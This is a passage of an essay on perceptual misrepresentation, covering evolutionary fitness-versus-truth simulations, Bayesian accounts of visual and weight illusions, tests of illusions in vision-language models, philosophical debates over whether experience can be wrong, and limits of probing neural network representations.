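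Berke and colleagues ran similar simulations with more tasks. Their agents saw 11 quantities of a resource in two colours, red and green. A strategy counted as accurate if one colour covered all the lower quantities and the other all the higher ones. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents and ran for 1,500 generations. An accurate strategy became the most common in 8 per cent of simulations with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

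In these simulations, an agent's perception could not change with its current task, and Berke and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute whether human perception is so inflexible. Their standard of accuracy is also modest, since dividing quantities into "low" and "high" omits most differences between them. Still, the results undermine the claim that selection for fitness generally works against accuracy.

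Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, examine a world with four equally likely states (00, 01, 10 and 11). A representation that keeps only the first digit carries one bit of information and always identifies that digit. Another, which merges 00 with 10 but separates the other two, carries 1.5 bits and identifies the first digit only 75 per cent of the time. For a single task, then, less information can be better if it includes what the task requires. But an animal that must also identify the second digit and tell whether the two digits differ needs to distinguish all four states to do all three tasks perfectly.

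Changes in the environment may have a similar effect. Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that apparently useless information can then raise fitness, up to a point. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that vision in particular needs accurate internal models of the surroundings.

### Whether the argument undermines its own evidence

In an essay for Edge's online collection *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that the concepts scientists use to describe their observations, such as cause, object, time and space, are "a species-specific adaptation, not an insight". But biologists learned about natural selection by observing organisms and fossils, which are physical objects in space and time. If these observations show only a useful interface, it is unclear why they should support a theory of how perception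 really evolved.

Hoffman's argument can be defended as starting from its opponents' beliefs. The abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) states the theorem conditionally, beginning with the assumption that perception involves inference about the objective world. Hoffman can use this assumption without believing it. But if the assumptions lead to a conflict, it follows only that at least one of them is false. The false assumption could be the model's narrow definition of the truth strategy, and the conflict would not show that the interface theory is true.

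A defender could also appeal to the abstract logic of selection, which applies to anything that makes varied copies of itself, whether or not space and time are real. But that logic can't establish that human perception arose through such a process, since the evidence for that comes from observation.

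## How perceptual systems produce illusions

Hoffman's argument concerns perception as a whole, but individual illusions are easier to study because an experimenter can measure an object and compare the measurement with what people report. Many illusions seem to come from how perception handles incomplete evidence.

### Why the image is not enough

The retina receives a flat image of a scene that has depth, and different scenes can produce the same image. *"Impossible" Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception* (2021) gives the example of a circular image, which could come from a sphere or from an elongated ellipsoid seen at the right angle. People normally see a sphere, arguably because the visual system treats some shapes and viewpoints as more likely than others.

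Motion is ambiguous too. An observer who watches a long straight edge through a small hole can see only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing visible. This *aperture problem* affects the early stages of vision because each motion-sensitive cell responds to a small patch of the image.

The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz held that a percept is the best guess about the world, given sensory data and past experience. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. It multiplies the *prior*, the probability of each state of the world before the data arrive, by the *likelihood*, the probability of the data in that state.

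The calculation is simple when both are bell curves. Suppose a visual system measures how fast something is moving along a line. The prior is centred on zero, so slow speeds are more common than fast ones, and the measurement contains random noise. The most probable speed is then:

estimate = measurement × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the measured speed is 10 and the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5, noise with a standard deviation of 5 gives an estimate of 10 × 25/(25 + 25), or 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives 10 × 25/(25 + 1), or about 9.6. The noisier the measurement, the closer the estimate is to zero.

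### Why faint patterns look slow

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used this idea to explain why low-contrast patterns appear to move more slowly than high-contrast ones. In their model, the noise affects measurements of brightness. A faint pattern changes the brightness at each point only slightly as it moves, so the same noise leaves more uncertainty about its speed. Reducing the contrast to a fifth makes the uncertainty five times as large, which would lower the estimate in the example above from 9.6 to 5. They suggest the effect may help explain why drivers speed up in fog.

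The model also explains errors of direction. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move roughly horizontally at both. Each edge's motion is compatible with many velocities (the aperture problem), and only the true velocity fits all the edges exactly. But the edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so a slower, diagonal velocity fits them almost as well. At low contrast, the assumption that slow speeds are more likely is enough to make that velocity the best estimate.

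Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a cursor. The model fitted their answers very well. It has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, and changing it a hundredfold did not alter the overall pattern. The researchers also compared the model with published data on moving lines, single gratings (striped patterns) and overlapping pairs of gratings. It reproduced the direction of the effects, though they adjusted the ratio by hand for each experiment.

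The model fit the speed of single gratings less well. In people, perceived speed depends mainly on the ratio of the two contrasts, which the basic model did not predict. It did better when the researchers replaced physical contrast with an estimate of perceived contrast. One earlier experiment had found that faint gratings look faster, not slower, when they flicker more than eight times a second, but its author could not reproduce this with a different method.

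In a commentary on the study, Geisler and Kersten (2002) remarked that the human visual system may be closer to optimal than people once believed. Whether it is depends on the prior, for which Weiss and colleagues acknowledged they had no direct evidence. They showed only that it accounts for much of the data. Their results are good evidence that people see as if they expected slow motion, but that expectation is optimal only if most motion in the images that reach the eye is actually slow, which they did not measure.

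### Optimal estimates that are wrong

An estimate is *optimal* here if no other use of the same information would give a smaller squared error on average, and *accurate* if it matches the object in front of the perceiver. The table compares the raw measurement with the optimal estimate when the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 5, so the estimate is always half the measurement. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

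| True speed | Typical error of the measurement | Average estimate | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

For fast objects, the system would be more accurate using the measurement alone. But if speeds follow the prior, only about 8 per cent of objects are that fast. Across all objects, using the prior reduces the typical error from 5 to about 3.5, so a system meant to keep overall error small should use it, even though it produces large errors about fast objects.

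Suppose an object moves at 10 and the system correctly measures 10, but its estimate is 5. The prior may also be correct, since it describes how common different speeds are, not this object's speed. The calculation contains no mistake. The estimate is still wrong, because its content is a speed of 5 and its target is moving at 10. Like the vervet monkey that flees from rustling grass, the system has misrepresented something without malfunctioning.

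The estimate might not be wrong if the perceptual state represents a probability distribution over speeds rather than a single speed. In this example the distribution is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a speed of 10 is unlikely but far from excluded. Weiss and colleagues used only the most probable speed, and they proposed testing whether human percepts reflect the whole distribution.

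### The size-weight illusion

When people lift two objects of equal weight that seem to be made of the same material, the smaller one feels heavier. As Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) explain in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, the simple account, in which perceived weight is a compromise between expectation and sensation, predicts the opposite. Suppose two boxes each weigh 400 grams, but their sizes lead someone to expect 300 grams for the small one and 500 for the large one. A compromise halfway between expectation and sensation would make them feel like 350 and 450 grams, so the large box would feel heavier.

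The size-weight illusion remains after a few lifts, when people's grip has adapted to the true weights of the boxes. It also persists in people who know that the weights are equal. Both findings are evidence against the idea that the large box feels lighter because people use too much force on it and are surprised by how easily it comes up.

Peters and colleagues proposed that the perceptual system compares three hypotheses: the objects are equally dense, the smaller is denser, or the larger is denser. Two objects that feel equally heavy best fit the hypothesis that the smaller is denser. In the model, this hypothesis also makes the smaller object more likely to be the heavier one, which pushes the weight estimate toward the illusion.

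In *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, Bays (2024) keeps the usual assumption that people expect large things to be heavy, and adds *efficient coding*, the assumption that the nervous system is most precise about the values it encounters most often. In a sample of everyday objects that people can lift, size and weight had a correlation of 0.67 on logarithmic scales. A large but light object is therefore unusual, and the nervous system represents its weight imprecisely. The weights compatible with the sensation extend further towards the light end than the heavy end, so the estimate, which is their average, is too low. The reverse holds for a small, heavy object. A Bayesian estimate can therefore move away from what the perceiver expected.

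Bays's model closely matched the strength of the illusion in 30 people Peters and colleagues had tested. However, the prior that best fitted their answers had about nine times as much spread in weight for a given size as the everyday objects did, so the model explains the pattern of answers better than its origin.

Both models had been tested only on pairs of objects of equal weight. In *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) asked 30 people to lift pairs of cubes and estimate both weights. The 15 cubes used differed in size, weight and density. The illusion occurred even when the densities differed very little, so it probably does not require a large surprise. A cube's density affected its perceived weight about three times as strongly when the two weights were similar as when they were very different.

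Peters and colleagues' model explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the errors across these pairs. Bays's model could not explain why the other cube in a pair mattered. Pisu and colleagues built an efficient-coding model that reproduced the errors well but wrongly predicted which judgements would vary most. The formula that best described their data combines the weights and densities of both cubes and explains 98 per cent of the variation in perceived weight, but they do not know why the brain would follow it.

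It is therefore unclear whether the error in this illusion lies in the feeling of heaviness or in the report of it. The lifter's grip adapts to the true weights, so the nervous system seems to have accurate information about them. If the feeling stands for weight, it is wrong, and no current model establishes that it is the best available estimate. But it might instead stand for some mixture of weight and density, in which case it could be accurate and the mistake would be to report it as weight.

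### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described the best-known illusion of length in 1889. A line with fins that spread outwards at its ends looks longer than an equally long line with fins that fold back like arrowheads.

The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system treats the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion as corners. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, while arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. If two lines have the same length on the retina, the more distant one must be longer, so the visual system makes it look longer. On this account, the retinal measurement is correct, and the error comes from applying a rule that works well for real corners to a flat drawing.

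Gregory's theory seemed to fit a study from the 1960s. Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world and reported that the illusion was weak in many non-European groups and almost absent among the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. The researchers suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among rectangular buildings.

In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion almost certainly doesn't come from growing up around the corners of rooms and buildings. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Guppies trained to approach the longer of two lines for food also chose the line with spreading fins, although they had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. People also experience the illusion by touch when the lines are raised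 ridges, even if they have been blind from birth. The illusion also occurs when the fins are replaced with curves or dots, which look nothing like the corners of a room.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from nine children in northern India who had been blind from early infancy because of dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and researchers tested the children soon after the eyepatch came off. All nine saw the illusion in every version. Critics have called the sample tiny and asked how much the children could see before surgery. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children would all choose the same line by chance only 1 time in 512, and that the children could not have learned about corners from a faint sense of light and dark.

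They also question the original data. Segall's team excluded more than half the participants from some groups, partly for choosing the illusory answer every time. Without these exclusions, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. Only the Zulu and the San lived mostly in round dwellings. South African miners were among the least susceptible participants, even though they worked in a highly constructed environment.

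This is a strong case against the claim that a carpentered environment creates the illusion, but it does not rule out a smaller effect of culture on the illusion's strength. Amir and Firestone say that they cannot explain every difference between groups, and the faults they find in the old data also make it poor evidence for uniformity across groups.

Their review does not settle what causes the illusion, and the cause determines where the error lies. Some theories hold that the visual system blurs the figure or puts the ends of the lines in the wrong places, which would be an error of measurement. Others explain the illusion by experience over evolutionary time. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves measured distances in natural scenes with a laser scanner and found that image lines with spreading fins tend to come from physically longer objects. They found the same pattern in scenes with and without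 buildings. If vision relies on this pattern, seeing the lines as unequal could be the best guess for lines in general, even though these two are equal.

Someone who has just measured the lines with a ruler knows they are equal, yet one still looks longer. The estimate that one is longer can be optimal for a visual system that has no access to the measurement, but not for the person as a whole.

### Illusions in artificial vision networks

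Some artificial networks make similar errors without being instructed to imitate people. In a brief survey, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists brightness illusions in networks that adapted to natural images and human-like brightness shifts in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. These errors differ from those caused by adversarial images, which researchers alter specifically to fool a network.

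An illusion inside a network need not affect its output. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) examines networks that remove noise from pictures. Activations in certain layers followed a standard model of how bright things look to people, with a rank correlation above 0.70, and grew as the illusion became stronger. But when the researchers injected these activations into the process that generates the output, the pixels did not measurably change. On Shea's account, the activations misrepresent brightness only if the network uses them for something, and this result gives some reason to doubt that it does.

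Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are trained on data that include famous illusions and explanations of them, so a model may recognise a figure and repeat what people say about it. To test for this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered 27 classic illusions so that the usual answer became false, for example by making one of two equal discs larger. They tested 15 models, and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly.

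OpenAI's GPT-5 was right about 92 per cent of the original illusions but only 4 per cent of the altered ones. When the researchers removed the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion, its accuracy fell much less, from 97 to 52 per cent. Its high score on the original illusions came mostly from giving the textbook answer. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) likewise concludes that such models rely on memory. However, Sun and colleagues found different causes in different models. In Claude Opus 4.1, memory and visual evidence seemed to compete, while some small Qwen models had poor vision.

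In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Some pictures showed the standard illusion, some reversed the shapes that cause it, and some left those shapes out. He collected 460,800 answers to differently worded questions.

When asked which line *is* longer, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13 per cent of cases, and Sonnet did so in less than 1 per cent. They gave it far more often when asked which line *looks* longer, even if the question had already stated the true answer. In one setting, Sonnet could reason before answering and did so in about a third of cases. In that setting, when the question had stated the true answer, 85 per cent of the answers that named a side named the illusory one. Sonnet's choice switched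 sides when Watanabe reversed the shapes, so a habit of answering "top" or "left" can't explain this. By his measures, the picture itself influenced Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer.

Other answers came from recognising the figure. The Ouchi pattern appears to move because its parts have different orientations. People see no motion when that difference is removed, but the models' answers still described the pattern as moving or shimmering in at least 94 per cent of cases. The answers also described a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose shapes faced the wrong way to suggest one.

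Watanabe also checked that the models could detect a real 10 per cent difference in length, size or brightness, and Sonnet almost always did. But these pictures lacked the shapes that cause the illusion, so the check does not show that Sonnet would notice a real difference inside a famous illusion figure, a test GPT-5 failed.

Even the answers that followed the picture may not be perceptual errors. Watanabe notes that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. If so, a model that says "the top line looks longer" is correctly describing human vision, and it also answers correctly when asked which line is longer. But it would also say the top line looks longer if its own processing exaggerated the line's length. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to examine the activations behind the answers, as Ranka and Chopra did with their denoising networks.

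## Whether the error lies in the experience or in the judgement

Bayesian models of illusion treat a percept as an estimate, which can be too high or too low. Some philosophers deny that conscious experience can be wrong in this way. On their view, someone who looks at the Müller-Lyer figure sees two equal lines, and any mistake lies in what the person then judges about them. This dispute grew out of an older argument that people never directly see physical objects.

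### The argument from illusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out the argument in steps, which a white wall in peculiar lighting can illustrate:

1. The wall looks yellow to someone, although it is white.
2. When something looks yellow to a person, the person is directly aware of something that is yellow.
3. The wall is not yellow, so the person is directly aware of something other than the wall.
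4. Illusory and accurate experiences are of the same kind.
5. So people are never directly aware of walls or other physical objects, even when they see them as they are.

Such experiences change gradually into one another, which gives some support to step 4. As the lighting changes, the wall may look less white and more yellow, with no point at which one kind of experience replaces another. Step 2, which the philosopher Howard Robinson calls the Phenomenal Principle, is more controversial. C. D. Broad defended it as an explanation of why things look the way they do. A penny seen from an angle looks elliptical, and he found it hard to understand why it would look elliptical rather than some other shape if nothing elliptical was before the mind.

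The argument also has a gap after step 3. That step implies that the person is aware of something yellow, but not that they are unaware of the wall, since they might be aware of both.

Philosophers who accept the argument say that people directly perceive *sense data*, which most later versions of the theory take to exist only in the mind. When the wall looks yellow, the person perceives a sense datum that really is yellow. The experience is therefore not mistaken, and the error lies in judging that the wall is yellow too. One difficulty is that a hen can look speckled without looking as if it has any definite number of speckles, whereas anything that really is speckled, including a sense datum, must have a definite number of them. It is also unclear how physical laws could govern objects that an experience brings into existence.

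*Intentionalists* reject step 2. They hold that the error is in the experience itself, because it represents the white wall as yellow.

*Naive realists* also reject step 2, but without appealing to content. They hold that seeing a wall is a relation between a person and the wall, and that this relation, like standing next to the wall, is neither true nor false.

### Illusion without false experience

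Naive realists have to explain how a white wall can look yellow if nothing represents it as yellow. In lectures published in 1962 as *Sense and Sensibilia*, J. L. Austin thought ordinary cases were not mysterious. If someone camouflages a church as a barn, people who look at it see a church that looks like a barn, and they are mistaken only if they conclude that it is a barn.

Brewer (2007), in *Perception and its objects*, similarly holds that an object looks red if, from that viewpoint and in that light, it has "visually relevant similarities" to standard examples of red things, meaning ones that matter to the physical processes behind vision. A white piece of chalk under red light reflects light much as a red object does in normal conditions. This similarity makes it understandable that someone would take the chalk to be red, but it exists whether or not anyone does.

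The walker who mistook crumpled paper for a cat would fit this account. The walker saw the paper, which did resemble a cat in its size and movement, and made the mistake of taking it for one.

### Travis's argument from looks

Travis (2004), in *The Silence of the Senses*, argues that experience has no content that could be false. It can mislead, but so can many things that represent nothing. Wilson (2018), in *Are the Senses Silent?*, reconstructs the argument from four conditions that Travis thinks his opponents accept:

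- The content represents things as being a certain way, truly or falsely.
- It gives the experience a "face value", which the perceiver can accept or reject.
- The perceiver receives it in the experience and does not supply it by making a judgement.
- The perceiver can recognise what it is.

Perceivers cannot recognise the content of an experience just by how things look, although that is the obvious way to try. Something that looks like a lemon also looks like a wax lemon, a lemon-shaped bar of soap and a hollowed-out lemon. The perceiver cannot tell from its look which of these the experience represents, so the experience has no single face value.

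In another sense of "looks", it may look to someone as if there is a lemon there and not a bar of soap, which selects one possibility. But if the same person had seen exactly the same shape and colour in a chemist's shop, it might have looked as if there was soap. The difference comes from what the person expects and is ready to conclude, so the content belongs to a judgement. Travis argues that no third sense of "looks" could be purely visual and also select one possibility, because a purely visual look fits too many.

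This resembles the disjunction problem, which concerns what makes a state mean *lemon* rather than *lemon or soap*. On Wilson's reading, Travis instead asks how the perceiver could tell which it means. One reply is that the experience represents only that something has a lemonish appearance. Wilson objects that this would be true of anything with that appearance, including the soap, so the experience could hardly ever be false.

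### Replies to Travis

In *Experience and Content*, Byrne (2009) defends perceptual content against Travis and Brewer, but thinks visual content is limited to roughly what the middle stages of visual processing produce. He appeals to a sense of "looks" that applies to features such as colour and shape and involves no comparison with other objects. If an experience represents only something yellow and oval, it is accurate about both the lemon and the soap, and the perceiver need not choose between them.

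Wilson replies that the same difficulty arises for colours and shapes. Something that looks blue also looks the way a white thing looks in blue light, and "looking blue" may just mean looking the way blue things look. He thinks neither side wins the argument. Byrne concedes part of his opponents' case by attributing perceptual error to false belief. One can therefore accept that perception has content without locating the error in perception itself.

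Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, argues from what experience is like that visual experiences have conditions under which they are accurate. When someone sees a cube, it always looks to have some properties, such as a colour and a location. If it looks red and cubical, then things are as they look, and the experience is accurate, only if something red and cubical is there. The experience conveys this condition to the perceiver, who will naturally come to believe that there is a red cube nearby. Hoping for a red cube with closed eyes, by contrast, does not present the cube as being there.

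Siegel's account also allows an experience to be partly accurate. In one of her examples, a blue fish in a tank looks blue but appears slightly to the right of where it really is.

Siegel also replies that looks do not fix the content of experience. Wilson thinks Travis would agree, since Travis is asking how perceivers recognise the content, whatever fixes it. That question is a problem for anyone who thinks both that evolutionary history determines what an experience represents and that people can recognise its content just by having the experience. A theorist could give up the second claim, though Wilson doubts that the content would then matter much to a person's conscious life. But one of the ways Siegel thinks experience conveys content does not require such recognition. When a person reaches for a doorknob, their hand adjusts to the knob's shape in advance, even if they have formed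 no explicit belief about the shape.

Other replies try to combine the two sides. Siegel argues that an experience can be a relation to a cube and still have accuracy conditions. Schellenberg (2011), in *Perceptual Content Defended*, argues that most objections to content apply only to theories in which the perceiver's relation to the world explains nothing. On her view, perceiving involves using capacities for singling things out, and someone who hallucinates uses the same capacities without singling out anything. This answers the complaint that content leaves out the object a person sees, but not Travis's argument, which applies to any theory that gives conscious experience this kind of content.

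### An illusion that survives knowledge

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer to people who have measured both and found them equal. This was a problem for an early form of intentionalism, which held that perceiving is simply acquiring a belief. On that view, a person who had measured the lines would believe both that they were equal and that they were not. David Armstrong, who defended the theory, weakened it to say that perception is a "potential belief".

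| Theory | Error if the viewer believes the lines are unequal | Error if the viewer knows they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Sense data | False belief | None |
| Perception as belief | False belief | False belief, alongside a true one |
| Experience with its own content | False experience and false belief | False experience |
| Naive realism | False belief | None |

If experience has its own content, we can simply say that a false experience persists after the measurement. Brewer has to say that the informed viewer is not wrong about anything. He explains the persistent appearance by the figure's similarity to a pair of lines at different depths, with the longer one further away.

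Brewer also argues that the illusion is a problem for the view that experiences have content. Suppose each line is 10 centimetres long and each of the four endpoints looks to be where it is. The experience then represents the endpoints of both lines as 10 centimetres apart, but it also represents the lines as unequal. No pair of lines could make that content accurate. He also asks which of the lines the experience misrepresents, and by how much.

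These objections are not decisive. Experimenters can ask people to adjust a plain line until it looks as long as each of the others in turn, which gives at least an estimate of both errors. Impossible content is also less strange if the visual system estimates positions and lengths separately. A map has a similar conflict if its printed distances don't match where the towns are drawn.

Brewer's explanation also has difficulties. A resemblance to lines at different depths probably does not explain the versions of the illusion that use dots or touch. In a later book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he also counts similarities in how the visual system handles the stimuli. The figure could then resemble a pair of unequal lines because the visual system processes both in similar ways. But if that processing explains why equal lines look unequal, it is natural to say that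 the visual system represents them as unequal. Brewer can reply that similar processing need not involve representation, but he would then have to explain the illusion without appealing to representation.

### Hallucination and the causal argument

Hallucinations are harder for naive realists to explain, because there is no object for the person to see. Brewer thinks some apparent illusions are partly hallucinatory. In Hermann's grid, for example, people seem to see pale grey patches where the white channels between black squares cross.

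If a feverish walker seems to see a cat on an empty street, the experience cannot be a relation to a cat. If seeing a real cat were the same kind of experience, it would not be a relation to a cat either. Most naive realists therefore deny that the two are of the same kind, a position called *disjunctivism*. On this view, when a cat seems to be there, the walker either sees a cat or is in some other state that they cannot tell apart from seeing one. Soteriou names Paul Snowdon, John McDowell and M. G. F. Martin among those who developed the idea, following earlier work by J. M. Hinton.

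The causal argument against disjunctivism starts from the brain state that immediately precedes an experience. When the walker sees a real cat, light from the cat produces that state. A scientist could in principle produce the same state in a laboratory with no cat present. If the same immediate cause always produces the same kind of effect, the two experiences are of the same kind.

Martin rejects this principle for seeing. If the cat is part of what it is to see a cat, then no event without a cat can be a case of seeing one, even if the brain is in the same state. Similarly, two people can say the same vows at a rehearsal and at their wedding, but only the wedding marries them.

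Opponents can then argue from the hallucination to the real sighting. The brain state is enough to produce the hallucination, and it also occurs when the walker sees a real cat. So the walker who sees the cat also has whatever kind of experience the hallucination is. That shared experience seems to explain why a cat appears to the walker to be there, and the real cat then adds nothing to the explanation.

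Martin answers that a hallucination of this sort has no positive nature of its own and is just a state that the person cannot distinguish, by introspection, from seeing a cat. Seeing a cat trivially fits this description too, but the description explains how things seem only by reference to what seeing a cat is like. The real cat is therefore still needed to explain how things seem to someone who sees it.

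The answer is consistent, but it gives very little information about what happens in a hallucination. It also fits animals badly, because if a dog cannot introspect, it cannot distinguish any of its experiences in this way, and Martin's description would apply to all of them equally. Siegel raises the related worry that philosophers usually define what a creature can distinguish in terms of what it can know.

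### What perceptual psychology assumes

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that science has refuted disjunctivism. Goldhaber (2019) explains in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?* that Burge holds that perceptual psychology groups accurate and inaccurate perceptions together if the same stimulation of the senses produces them. The Bayesian model of motion illusions does this, since it computes the same speed from the same image, whatever object produced the image.

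According to Burge and Burge (2022), the standard view in vision science is that percepts represent features of the environment, such as an object's shape, rather than features of the retinal image. Tyler Burge holds that psychologists therefore explain vision in terms of states that are accurate only under certain conditions, and that these conditions partly determine what kind of state each one is.

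This is good evidence that the visual system contains states that can be wrong, although Egan would treat their content as a gloss that theorists add. It is weaker evidence about conscious experience, because a disjunctivist can accept that the walker's visual system is in the same state with or without a cat and still hold that only one of the two experiences is a case of seeing a cat. Subotić (2023), in *Misfiring*, reports that Goldhaber thinks Burge's arguments fail when compared with the perceptual psychology literature.

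Wilson makes a similar point about Travis's argument, which concerns what experience represents to a conscious person. The argument is compatible with *subpersonal* representations, which belong to parts of the visual system and need not be available to the person. For example, an electrode might put part of the brain into a state that normally has a different cause, and that state could then misrepresent. The argument is also compatible with misrepresentation by a toad's prey detector or a rat's place cells, because no one needs to recognise what their states represent.

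A naive realist can therefore say that a state in the visual system overestimates the length of one of the Müller-Lyer lines, while the person sees two equal lines and, after measuring them, judges them correctly. An intentionalist will reply that if this error explains why one line looks longer, it is an error in the experience too. The naive realist has to treat the error as a cause of the experience and not part of it.

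## How to tell that a neural network's internal state is wrong

Researchers can look for errors in a neural network without first settling what conscious experience is. They can record any activation, change it and run the network again. The hard part is deciding which activations represent something and when they are wrong.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on philosophical theories of content to propose criteria that researchers can test on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, relative to some task, if it meets three conditions:

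- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Suppose a model has read "The dogs in the park" and must choose between "is" and "are". A pattern in its internal state represents *plural subject* if it differs between singular and plural subjects, later layers use that difference to choose the verb, and it could occur by mistake with a singular subject. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, Dretske's strict notion of information would rule out such mistakes, so the information the pattern carries must be of a weaker, statistical kind.

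Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps versions of the information and use criteria but drops the misrepresentation criterion. Like Shea, Harding expects accuracy to explain success and error to explain failure. Yetman objects that a representation explains neither by itself. A driver with a perfect map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they line up the compass rose backwards, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, yet nobody can know something false.

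These examples show that a researcher can identify a representation without first finding an error in it, but not that a representation could be incapable of error. The highway map is wrong about most of the city, and someone who knows that it is raining has a belief that would have been false on a dry day. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a test that a theory of content must pass, not as part of what gives a state its content. On this view, researchers can work out what a state represents from the information it carries and how it is used. But if the content they assign makes every occurrence of the state accurate, it is probably the wrong content.

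### Whether the mistake is the probe's or the network's

Researchers usually test for information with a probe, which they train on the true answers. Chalmers notes that they must therefore know these answers, which is easy for a board game and much harder for most real questions. Even when researchers know the answers, the answers describe the world and not the network's internal state. If the network has made a mistake, a probe that reads its state correctly will disagree with the true answer, and the researcher will count this as the probe's error.

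Suppose an image network has a state that its later layers use as evidence of a horse. As with the person at the field gate, the state occurs for 57 of 60 horses and 4 of 40 cows. One probe detects only this state. Another also picks up information about coat markings, which the same layer carries but the later layers don't use.

| | Says "horse" for | Agrees with the true labels | Agrees with the network's state |
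|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the state | 57 horses, 4 cows | 93 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Probe that adds coat markings | 59 horses, 0 cows | 99 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

The second probe fails to show six of the network's seven mistakes, even though it is better by the usual measure. Training a probe harder to match the truth can make it worse at showing what the network has got wrong.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several other limits of probing. Probes can extract much information even from networks with random weights, so a high score may mean little unless it is compared with the score on such a network. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang assigned random labels to words and trained the same kind of probe on them. They used the term *selectivity* for the difference between a probe's score on the real labels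 and its score on the random ones. If a probe scores 97 per cent on real parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels, its selectivity is only 7 points, and much of its success comes from memorisation. Simple linear probes tended to have higher selectivity than more complex ones.

A selective probe can still find information that the network never uses. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from a language model and found that a property could be easy for a probe to read without mattering much to the model's predictions. Other work suggests that networks do use some of the information probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching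 verbs to subjects in sentences designed to test this.

Probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, but the problem of how to interpret its results remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

### Errors that look like extra meanings

A researcher could avoid labels by listing everything that activates a state, but the list would mix errors with extra meanings. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I* raises this problem. Suppose a network that removes noise from pictures activates its horse state for a dark picture of a cow and turns the cow into a horse as it cleans up the picture. The state will then look *polysemantic*, as if it stood for several things, when in fact it is sometimes wrong.

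A similar question arises for a well-known unit found in 2024 in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. As Chalmers explains, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the model's activations using millions of units, only about a hundred of which are active at a time. One unit responded strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, but other bridges could activate it too. The unit might have misrepresented them as the Golden Gate, or it might have represented something broader. Other bridges might also have activated it merely by association, as hearing the name Fido can bring a dog to mind. When the researchers amplified the unit, Claude talked obsessively about the Golden Gate. This is some evidence that the unit represented that bridge specifically, but it does not establish that the unit's response to another bridge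 was an error.

The dialogue suggests looking at what training optimised a state to respond to, as teleosemantics does with evolution. One reader objected that people mean something else by a mistaken perception, since someone can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors. Like Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, the reader proposed looking at predictions. If a state leads an observer to expect that a flashlight is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, the state may well mean *horse or cow at night*. An observer who confidently expected a horse would be wrong.

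This test suits the network that removes noise, because the details it adds amount to predictions about the animal. It is less useful for a classifier like the one shown painted wrinkles. But it does show that we should look for evidence about a state's content in its effects as well as its causes.

### Standards for belief-like states

Much of this research aims to find out what language models take to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

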